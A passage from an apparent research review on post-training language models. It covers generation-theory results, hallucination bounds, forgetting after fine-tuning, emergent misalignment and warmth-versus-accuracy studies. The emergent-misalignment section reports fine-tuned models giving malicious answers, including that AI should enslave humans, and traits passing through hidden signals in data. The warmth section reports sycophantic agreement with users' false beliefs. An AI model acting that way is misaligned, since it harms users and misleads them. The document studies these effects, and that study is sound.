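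Kalavasis and colleagues worked out when a generator can be consistent and miss only finitely many valid strings. Each candidate language must contain a finite set of strings such that any smaller candidate containing that set lacks only finitely many of the larger one's strings. A collection made up of the set of all numbers and every set that omits just one number meets this condition. The regular languages, which are the sets of strings that simple pattern-matching rules can describe, do not, and human languages are far more complicated than those.

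They also found that the task gets harder if the generator must eventually stop changing, as a model does when its developers stop training it. On the list "all numbers, or all but one", a fixed generator that leaves out only finitely many numbers can still produce infinitely many it has never seen, and any of those might be the invalid one.

### What examples of mistakes add

The conflict disappears when the generator receives invalid strings marked as invalid. In the numbers example, it can assume the target is "all numbers" until a number arrives marked invalid. If none ever does, the assumption was right from the start. If 4 arrives marked invalid, the generator drops 4 and is exactly right from then on.

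The same approach works for every countable list, because Gold's method identifies the target and a generator can then produce all of it and nothing else. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for feedback in post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies mostly good examples, whereas failed unit tests and rejected answers also give the model some information about the boundary between good and bad answers. On this view, feedback could reduce a model's errors without shrinking its range.

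The theorem doesn't guarantee that it will, because it assumes that every string eventually arrives with a correct mark. Real feedback covers a tiny fraction of possible answers, and some of it is wrong. Preference judgements fit the assumption particularly poorly. A judge who prefers one bedtime story to another hasn't called the second invalid, but training makes it less likely anyway. A program that checks answers comes closer to what the theorem requires.

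The theorem concerns an ideal learner that keeps every candidate the marks allow. Ordinary reinforcement learning can use the same information poorly and lose a correct method even when every reward is accurate.

Charikar and Pabbaraju also study a version, inspired partly by RLHF, in which the generator can check at each step whether one string of its choice is valid. They note that this makes even identifying the target possible for many lists. But the generator has to check the right strings, and a model that gets feedback only on the answers it already tends to give learns little about the rest.

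### Covering part of a language

Requiring a generator to produce every valid string is a severe test, so researchers later studied how large a share it can produce. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, put the target's strings in a fixed order and measure the fraction of the first N that the generator ever outputs. The generator's density is the level this fraction stays above, or keeps returning to, as N grows. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm has a density of zero on some lists.

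No generator can guarantee a density above 1/2, even if it knows the target, because only new strings count and the adversary can always reveal the earliest one left. If the adversary takes 1, the generator can take 2, then the adversary takes 3, and so on. Kleinberg and Wei's first algorithm guaranteed a density of at least 1/8 on every countable list. Their *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raised the guarantee to 1/2, so by this measure not knowing the target doesn't lower the best worst-case guarantee. The paper also covers adversaries that never reveal part of the target. If the adversary ever reveals only 40% of it, the guarantee is 20%.

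The positive result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because density counts everything a generator outputs while it keeps learning, whereas breadth concerns what it could output at one moment. In the example with the integers, a generator that has seen nothing below −5 has reason not to go below −5 for now. When −100 appears, it can begin to output the integers in between. A released model is more like the generator at one moment in that process. Kleinberg and Wei also show that the share of the target covered can differ enormously between moments. On some lists, a generator that has to name a candidate inside the target must keep returning to candidates that cover an arbitrarily small share of it.

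A high average density can also hide large gaps. Suppose we delete the stretch from 2^k to 2^k + k from the whole numbers for every k. Only about 0.01% of the numbers up to two million are missing, and the share keeps falling toward zero, so the remaining numbers have density 1. But the gaps grow longer without limit. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) therefore measure density inside every large window. They are motivated by embeddings, where a gap might correspond to a neglected topic or style. They prove that on some lists, every generator that eventually stops making mistakes must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty.

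How bad this gets depends on the list. Kleinberg and Wei's *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) calculates the best possible guarantee exactly when the strings lie along a single line. It can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and one generator achieves the best value for every possible target at once. With two or more dimensions, that is no longer always true. A generator that does as well as possible for one target may have to do worse for another, so its designer has to decide which targets matter more. (In two or more dimensions, geometry alone can force gaps even when the generator knows the target. Kleinberg and Wei exclude this effect by ignoring regions that contain very few valid strings for their size.)

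Accepting more errors doesn't always give a generator more range. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies generators that may keep making mistakes forever, at a limited rate. On some uncountable collections, a generator can eventually stop making mistakes but covers only a vanishing share of the target. Allowing errors at any rate, however high, doesn't increase that share, because the generator lacks information about the target that more errors can't supply.

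### Possible answers and typical answers

Breadth depends only on whether a string has any chance of appearing. A model that produced the same story 999,999 times in a million, with the remaining probability spread over all other good stories, would have full breadth, even though its users would almost always get the same story. A model would lack full breadth if it could never produce one particular valid sentence, even if its stories varied so widely that no user would notice.

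The impossibility theorem therefore doesn't explain why sixteen stories from Olmo 3 contain fewer ideas after post-training. Of the three kinds of range, coverage is the closest to breadth, because pass@k with unlimited attempts also depends only on whether the chance of success is above zero. But coverage requires only one correct solution, rather than all of them as breadth does.

Consistency is just as strict. A model that samples from its full range of probabilities normally gives every string some chance, including incorrect ones, so it automatically has breadth but can never be consistent. Sampling settings that cut off unlikely tokens can reduce some of those chances to zero. But users care how often errors occur, and a one-in-a-trillion error is not a practical problem.

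The theorems also don't limit how many examples a generator may need before it succeeds, so it might need more than any developer could collect. They also assume a sharp line between valid and invalid strings, which fits programs better than stories. I think the reason for the limit applies to real models better than the limit itself does. Correct examples alone don't show where the correct answers stop, so a learner trying to avoid errors has reason to keep to a much narrower range than the full set of correct answers.

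### Guessing at facts seen once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), an earlier paper, does address how often a model makes errors. It covers arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch and where, which a model can't work out from general rules. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with probability of about z occur, on average, in about a fraction z of real text. Training a base model to predict text pushes it towards calibration.

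Suppose the training data contain a million true reports of what people had for lunch, and 300,000 of them appear exactly once. A standard statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate, implies that about 30% of future reports won't be in the data. About 30% of the reports a calibrated model generates must therefore also be absent from the data. The model can't distinguish true unseen reports from false ones, and there are far more possible false ones, so nearly all the unseen reports it generates will be false.

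In general, for at least 99% of possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections.

One correction is 7/√n for n training documents, or 0.7 percentage points here. The other is negligible when false statements of the same kind far outnumber true ones. The proof also assumes, roughly, that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the rest. The model in the example gets at least about 29% of its lunch reports wrong if it is perfectly calibrated, and at least about 9% if it is miscalibrated by 20 points.

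The title of Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* makes the result sound more general than it is. They find no statistical reason for a model to make up facts that appear many times in its training data, or to get arithmetic wrong. They also warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can reduce it, though it makes the model less calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) likewise treats hallucination as inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which both papers reprint, show that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and matched it less well afterwards.

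The bound does describe a loss of range. A model that avoids making up lunches by repeating only those in its training data also never produces a true report that the data lacked. This doesn't hurt someone who wants accurate reports, because the model couldn't have distinguished those true reports from its inventions. The bound doesn't apply to fiction, where inventing a lunch isn't an error.

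## Does training one narrow skill change unrelated behaviour?

Training a model on one narrow task often changes how well it does other tasks, for better or worse. In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on the same maths problems by different methods, and one copy became much better at programming while the other became worse. Side effects like these are a more direct test of whether tasks share a common ability than correlations between finished models.

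### The alignment tax

Developers first studied the reverse effect, because they worried that training models to be helpful in open-ended conversation would weaken exact skills. They called this loss the alignment tax.

In their simplest test in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) left the models' weights unchanged and placed a 4,600-word prompt before each task. The prompt contained fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two sets of short Python tasks, it made small models noticeably worse but improved the two largest, which had 13 and 52 billion weights. On Lambada, a test of guessing a passage's last word, models of every size scored slightly lower with the prompt, though changes in formatting affected scores far more.

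Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did change the weights. They trained GPT-3 on example answers and then with RLHF to produce InstructGPT, whose answers their labellers preferred to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But RLHF by itself lowered the largest model's scores on several benchmarks. These are the results with a few worked examples in each prompt:

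| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After RLHF | RLHF plus original training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic from a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

For the last column, the team also trained the model to predict the next word in text from GPT-3's original training data, using eight passages for every RLHF attempt. This recovered most of the losses with little effect on the labellers' preferences. It helped less when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that setting, DROP scores fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the added text raised them only to 15.2.

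In a model with 1.3 billion weights, even a KL penalty 100 times the usual strength did not remove the losses, and it lowered the model's reward.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* helps explain why including old data in training can preserve old skills. In a simplified setting with one old behaviour and one new one, the model that best fits the SFT data never shows the old behaviour if all the examples are new. If 10% of the examples show the old behaviour, the best-fitting model shows it 10% of the time. Next-word prediction on old text should protect old skills for the same reason.

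The same weights could therefore support both InstructGPT's new helpfulness and most of the skills it had lost. The first training recipe had not rewarded the model for keeping those skills.

### Maths practice and other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning generally carried more of their maths gains over to other tasks than models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). But the models differed in many other ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment.

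They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, using only solutions with correct final answers. They trained another copy on the same problems with GRPO, which rewarded correct final answers.

| Test | Base model | SFT on maths | Reinforcement learning on maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four sets) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
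| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following precise instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation about a text | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both methods improved science and planning, so some of what the model learned was useful beyond maths. The two methods had opposite effects on programming and conversation. A general ability that rises with maths practice can't explain this difference on its own, because both copies of the model became much better at maths.

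Some of the losses look more like a failure to answer in the expected form than a loss of knowledge. HaluEval is usually a yes-or-no test of whether an answer contains made-up facts, so guessing should score about 50%. The SFT model scored 2%, down from the base model's 36%. The planning gains may partly come from learning to answer in the expected form, because the base model had very little training in answering questions.

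Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index that divides a model's relative gain on other tasks by its relative gain in maths. The index can mislead when the gain in maths is small. A second SFT model, trained on solutions without the long reasoning, averaged 29% on four tasks that need little reasoning, while the first averaged 21%. Yet the second model's index was far worse (−250 against −41) because it had gained little in maths.

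### How far training moves a model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that a model forgets more the further training moves it from its starting point, and that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same problems because it tends to find a solution closer to that point. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, trying many settings for both SFT and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, the GRPO models scored nearly as well as before on six unrelated benchmarks, while the SFT models lost much more, especially after maths training.

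The team measured the distance between the original and trained models as their KL divergence, using only prompts from the new task. A curve based on this distance alone accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

The team then trained a small network to separate the effect of distance from that of the training method. The network first learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, and was then trained only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit, so there were many ways to be right. Distance accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever method the team used. The size of the change in the weights accounted for at most 58%.

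In the most informative test, the team calculated which set of fully correct answers was closest to the network's existing behaviour, then used SFT to teach it those answers. This network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. At least in the toy task, then, forgetting depends on which correct answers the network learns, not on SFT itself.

The earlier base model, which used method A in 40% of attempts and B in 10% and otherwise failed, shows how large the difference can be. If training only removes the mistakes, the new model's divergence from the base model is log 2 ≈ 0.69, and no fully correct model can be closer. If it imitates a teacher who always uses B, the divergence is log 10 ≈ 2.30. Both models are always right, but the second has moved much further. (These figures put the trained model first in the divergence, as the paper's theorem does. Putting the base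 model first predicted forgetting slightly better in the toy task, where the other order still accounted for 93%.)

Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why changing a model's outputs on one task damages its performance on others, and tests from 2026 give the distance rule mixed support. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that larger divergences went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each correlation used only six measurements, so the evidence is weak either way. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined circuits, groups of components that work together on a task, in the same 3-billion-weight model. Reinforcement learning preserved more circuits than SFT did but learned the new task more slowly, and divergence alone didn't fully predict the forgetting.

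*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting that depends on how far the model moves on the *old* task's prompts. A KL penalty on new prompts protects the old task only if those prompts are similar to the old ones. That may be part of why a stronger penalty didn't restore InstructGPT's benchmark scores.

Forgetting also depends on how well the teacher and student match, as the distance rule would suggest. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on solutions from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Google's Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen3-14B, which is from the same family as the teacher. On graduate-level science questions, the Qwen model trained this way even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning.

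### Gentler and more selective training

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from aggressive training settings. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool use with different learning rates (the size of each update) and batch sizes (the number of examples per update). A model trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1 point lower on tool use than the top-scoring model, but 9 points higher on a set of earlier abilities. In another case, where an earlier study had reported severe forgetting from SFT, SFT with different settings matched GRPO's gains with almost no forgetting.

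The team's main comparison was with self-distillation, in which the model practises on its own answers while a copy that has seen an example solution corrects it. On science, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. The exception was bar-exam questions, where SFT gained only 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5 when the team allowed a loss of at most 3 points elsewhere.

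Shenfeld and colleagues had already tried many SFT settings, and *RL's Razor* found the widest gap in maths, which was not among Joshi and colleagues' three main tasks. Reinforcement learning probably has an advantage, but careful tuning can often make it small.

Joshi and colleagues also found that most of the losses came on tasks where the model has to write something, such as code, a maths solution or a refusal, while multiple-choice scores held up much better. This fits the HaluEval result, since a model may retain knowledge that it no longer expresses properly.

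Most of the earlier abilities also declined together as the settings changed. Updates that are too large could damage many separate abilities at once, so this shared decline doesn't establish that there is one general ability.

Training can also use only some of the words in each example. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) looked for places where a model is almost certain of the next word but the example contains a different one. Such conflicts are common in supervised fine-tuning data and rare in text the model writes itself. Leaving those words out of training nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. A model trained this way might also keep some of its confident mistakes, so the method suits teaching new skills better than correcting errors.

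### Emergent misalignment

Training on code can also change how a model answers questions unrelated to code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each example answer contained a security flaw without a comment pointing it out. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

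The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers to 20% of selected unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or recommended something illegal. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this behaviour emergent misalignment. They chose questions that might reveal it, so these percentages don't describe ordinary conversations.

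The effect did not appear in controls where the researchers trained the model on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. They therefore suggest that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent. Someone who secretly puts a flaw in a stranger's program, unlike someone who writes a flawed example for a lesson, is probably untrustworthy in other ways.

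Misaligned answers became more common when the questions asked for a reply in the form of code, and they also appeared in a base model that the team had fine-tuned on insecure code. Training data that looks harmless can also cause misalignment. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model became misaligned after training on number sequences from a misaligned model, although the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

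Gentler training hasn't solved emergent misalignment as well as it solves forgetting. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule and found no strong run that stayed better aligned while learning the narrow task equally well. Betley and colleagues found no point in training where stopping early would be a simple fix. This may be because forgetting affects abilities that the training examples never exercise, whereas every insecure answer is also an example of bad character.

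Reinforcement learning usually preserves a model's old skills, but it too can spread a bad habit to other subjects if the reward favours it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for bad advice on subjects such as health and car maintenance, and it became misaligned on other subjects as well.

### Directions for character

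Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. As a model processes each word, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across such a list, and researchers can "steer" a model by adding that pattern to its activations or subtracting it while the model writes.

To find candidate directions, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns. The team took the 1,000 of its 2.1 million patterns that had strengthened most after training on bad advice and tested each by steering. Ten had the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest of these, which the team calls the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models when subtracted. The team kept the steering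 weak enough that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

After a model became misaligned from training on insecure code, training it on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment completely. The first round of training had evidently not destroyed the model's ability to behave well.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar directions in four open models. Steering a previously well-behaved model with just one of these directions produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The team searched a million web documents for text linked to the directions and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The models had apparently learned to imitate villains from stories, and the narrow training made them do so more often.

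This is good evidence that code and conversation share something, but what they share looks more like character than skill. The same disposition can affect a program and a piece of advice even if the model uses different abilities to write them. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't show that a model which codes more reliably must also write better or duller stories. (Training models to be warm raises a similar question about a trait that developers might want.)

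### What would show separate machinery?

Neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which one injury harms ability X and spares Y, while another harms Y and spares X. The equivalent for language models would be to train the same starting model in two ways, one that changes X but not Y and another that does the reverse. The first result alone wouldn't be enough to show that X and Y are separate, because Y might be harder to change or the test of Y less sensitive.

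Betley and colleagues' experiments suggest that training can change at least two kinds of unsafe behaviour largely separately. Models trained on insecure code gave malicious answers to innocent questions but usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but usually didn't give malicious answers to innocent questions.

Evidence for maths and writing is thinner. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) applied several post-training methods to the same small models. For SmolLM-3B, GRPO raised the maths score from 7.30 to 7.60 and lowered writing from 3.80 to 3.65, while KTO lowered maths to 7.20 and raised writing to 4.55. On Llama-3.2-3B, KTO again lowered maths and raised writing, but SimPO improved both. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise, but they don't suggest that maths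 and writing scores have to rise or fall together.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) offers a more direct test. It fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered the score on an honesty test from 56% to 46%. The researchers then steered the fine-tuned model with an honesty direction taken from the original version. The honesty score rose to 75–79%, well above the original 56%, but 21–24% of answers were still misaligned, so honesty and the wider misalignment evidently overlap only in part.

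None of these dissociations involves spread or coverage. The closest case is the Olmo 3 model trained only on precise instructions, which kept nearly all of its spread, but it shows only half of the pattern. Convincing evidence would be one direction that makes a model's stories more varied without affecting its proofs, and another that makes its proofs more reliable without affecting how varied its stories are.

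## Does training for warmth make a model less accurate?

Fine-tuning a model to sound warmer can make it give more wrong answers and agree more often with users who are mistaken. Researchers disagree about how much of this damage comes from the warmth and how much from the fine-tuning itself. Warmth is part of open-ended quality, at least in a delicate conversation, and it seems like something a developer could change without affecting factual accuracy. The dispute is therefore a fairly direct test of whether developers can set a model's manner and accuracy separately.

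### Making five models warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with 1,617 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers to sound like a close and supportive friend without changing the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations with supervised fine-tuning: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o. Human raters found the trained models warmer than the originals.

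The team asked both versions of each model questions from four sets with definite answers. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if about a relative), 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo (125 questions about conspiracy theories and other false claims) and 4.9 on TriviaQA (general knowledge). The Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026) gives the example of a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models say it can't, but a warm one might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

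Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between models and question sets. The rise was 11.9 points when the team added a sentence in which the user sounded sad, and 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the originals.

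Researchers call a model sycophantic when it endorses a user's beliefs whether or not they are true. The 11-point gap includes errors that the warm models would have made without the user's false belief. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the gap in error rates between the warm and original models was 7.6 points when users stated no belief and 11.0 when they stated a false one, so the false belief added about 3.4 points.

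### Average losses and worst cases

The paper's abstract gives the rise in errors as 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages. The tables in the paper's earlier version cover 18 kinds of question for each of the five models, and the gap between the warm and original models ranges from 0.25 to 27.5 points. The gap is above 10 points in only about a third of the combinations of model and question type, most of them involving Mistral-Small and Qwen.

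| Model | Plain question | User sounds sad | User states a false belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

*Extra errors made by the warm version, in percentage points.*

Sadness greatly widened the gap for both Llama models and Qwen, but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. The 11.9-point average therefore doesn't describe a tendency all warm models share.

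In the university's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) say that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". That figure is close to the worst case. Qwen's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 49.3% when users expressed both sadness and a false belief. For plain questions, a drop of about 7 points is a better estimate, and GPT-4o's drop was about 4 points.

### Ruling out other causes

The warm models still did about as well as the originals on some tests. On GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, they scored within 3 points, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

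The warm models' shorter answers explain little of their loss of accuracy. Their answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. Adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors from 7.43 points to 6.99.

Ibrahim and colleagues also prompted the original models to be warm, without any training. The effects were smaller and less consistent than with training. On plain questions, the warm prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy by 4.1 points but raised Llama 70B's by 4.4. When users stated a false belief, Qwen's accuracy fell by 9.3 points and Llama 70B's rose by 0.5.

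In its most important control, the team trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" style. If the conversations or the training process had caused the errors, the cold models should have made more errors too. Instead, the changes in their error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns their tone also learns to avoid contradiction. They also suggest that human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness during preference tuning. Both ideas fit the shared-pressure explanation.

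### The same conversations in their original tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that this experiment needed another control, a model trained on the same conversations with the answers unchanged. They rebuilt the dataset at a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. One kept the original tone, one was warm throughout, and one was "adaptive". The adaptive version was direct for facts and code, firm when correcting mistakes, professional for medical or legal matters, and warm for personal troubles.

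They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size on each version. These are the average scores of the three models:

| Test | Before training | Original tone | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| GSM8K | 68% | 55% | 60% | 62% |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | 50% | 46% | 55% | 70% |
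| Empathy in counselling answers (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 | 3.28 |

Training in the original tone hurt performance about as much as training for warmth, and sometimes more. It lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 14 points, while the warm version gained 2. DeepSeek lost 27 points with the original tone and 23 with the warm one. In the 30 comparisons that exclude the empathy test, the warm version scored higher than the original-tone version in 16, lower in 11 and the same in 3.

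Shi and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell mainly because the models were trained on long chats but tested mostly on single questions. On this view, the drop was the ordinary forgetting that fine-tuning can cause, and it was attributed to warmth because nobody had tested the original tone.

Llama's 14-point loss is weaker evidence of lost mathematical ability than it looks. Before warmth training, Llama scored 39% on GSM8K in Shi and colleagues' study but 77% in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. Shi and colleagues asked for the answer in a fixed data format, and switching to a warm prompt, without any warmth training, raised the score to 65%. Since the score depends so much on the wording of the prompt, it could also have fallen because training changed how the model formats its answers.

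### Why the controls point to different causes

Suppose the effects of training are additive. Let c be the change in accuracy from training on the original conversations, w the further change from rewriting them warmly, and k the further change from rewriting them coldly. Ibrahim and colleagues measured c + w and c + k, while Shi and colleagues measured c and c + w.

On plain questions, Llama 70B's accuracy fell 4.8 points after warm training and rose 7.1 points after cold training. Both changes include any effect of fine-tuning itself, regardless of tone. If that effect is zero, warmth lowered accuracy by 4.8 points. If fine-tuning itself lowered accuracy by 5 points, warmth had almost no effect and coldness raised accuracy by 12.1 points. The cold control therefore shows that warm training is worse for accuracy than cold training, but not whether this is because warmth harms accuracy or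 because directness improves it.

Qwen 32B provides better evidence that warmth reduces accuracy. It lost 9.7 points with warm training and only 1.2 with cold training. If the training conversations had caused the larger loss, the cold style would have had to cancel nearly all of the damage. The simpler explanation is that warmth caused most of it.

The original-tone control measures c directly, but under conditions that probably made it larger. Shi and colleagues trained on nearly ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues and at twice the learning rate, although for one pass through the data instead of two. Their models were also small. Llama 3.1 8B is the only model in both studies, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't train a cold version of it. It lost 8.6 points on MMLU in their study, so even their lighter training may have damaged it more generally. The conversations could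 therefore have caused much of the loss in Shi and colleagues' small models, while warmth could have caused most of the loss in Qwen 32B.

The original-tone version isn't a perfect baseline either, because its answers came straight from old ChatGPT logs. If rewriting them to sound warmer also improved them in other ways, the warm models learned from better examples, which could hide some of the harm from warmth.

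The studies also tested accuracy differently. Ibrahim and colleagues let models answer in free text and counted an answer as correct if any part of it matched the right one, so added friendly text didn't lower the score. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, and required an exact match on TriviaQA. A model choosing between A and B has little opportunity to soften a correction. Ibrahim and colleagues found little loss on MMLU and GSM8K too, so the results disagree less than the papers' titles suggest.

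Some of Shi and colleagues' own results show warmth reducing accuracy without fine-tuning, when there is no new training data to cause forgetting. When they gave the original Llama 8B the warm prompt that Ibrahim and colleagues had used, its TruthfulQA score fell from 74% to 58% and its score on a medical reasoning test fell from 43% to 22%. GPT-4o-mini held up much better on both tests, but its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%, perhaps partly because exact-match scoring penalises rephrased answers.

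### Matching the training to the task

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. Many came from the training portions of the same benchmarks, including GSM8K and MedQA. GPT-4o wrote two sets of answers. One was warm throughout, and the other used a tone chosen for each source, such as direct for maths and firm for correcting users.

Training on the second set removed most of the loss. Llama's GSM8K score rose by 2 points and DeepSeek's didn't change. But the uniformly warm set worked nearly as well: Llama lost 1 point and DeepSeek lost none. On TruthfulQA and MedQA, the uniformly warm models scored slightly higher on average than the adaptive ones. Matching the training data to the tests therefore seems to have protected accuracy more than tone did. The smaller dataset also meant less training, which may have reduced the damage by itself.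 These causes can't be separated because this stage had no original-tone version.

Uniform warmth still clearly worsened performance on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, for example when a user asks for an article proving that the moon landings were fake.

| Model | MASK score before training | Uniformly warm | Adaptive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
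| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

With only 125 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to about 9 points. But the adaptive version scored higher than the warm one for all three models, both here and on the ShareGPT conversations. Tone may not be the only reason, because GPT-4o wrote new answers for each set, and its firm answers may have corrected mistakes that its warm answers didn't.

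The task-matched training also changed the models' manner less than the ShareGPT training. The average empathy score in counselling was 3.66 before training and 3.60 after uniformly warm training, compared with 4.26 for the warm models trained on ShareGPT. Other empathy scorers usually ranked warm models highest, so the models' manner probably changed somewhat. Still, if accuracy holds after a small change in manner, that is weak evidence that it would hold after a large one.

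A separate experiment with reinforcement learning produced similar losses. Shi and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B mainly for empathy, and its counselling score rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Its GSM8K score stayed at 87%, but its TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about 6 points. The experiment didn't use the ShareGPT chats they had blamed for the earlier losses. This was a single run on one model, so the result is only suggestive.

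### Agreement that training barely changed

Sycophancy remained high whatever the tone. Shi and colleagues tested it by asking models questions about philosophy, language research and politics after the user had stated a view. Every fine-tuned model sided with the user more than 90% of the time. The best prompt, which told the model to put accuracy before warmth, reduced Llama's rate to 77%.

Warmth training hardly raised these rates, but they had little room to rise because the original models already sided with the user 94% to 96% of the time. The questions also concerned opinions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues tested false statements of fact. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that these two kinds of sycophancy had distinct representations in Llama 3.1 8B but almost the same one in Google's Gemma 3 12B. A result about opinions in Llama is therefore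 weak evidence about whether warmth makes it accept false claims.

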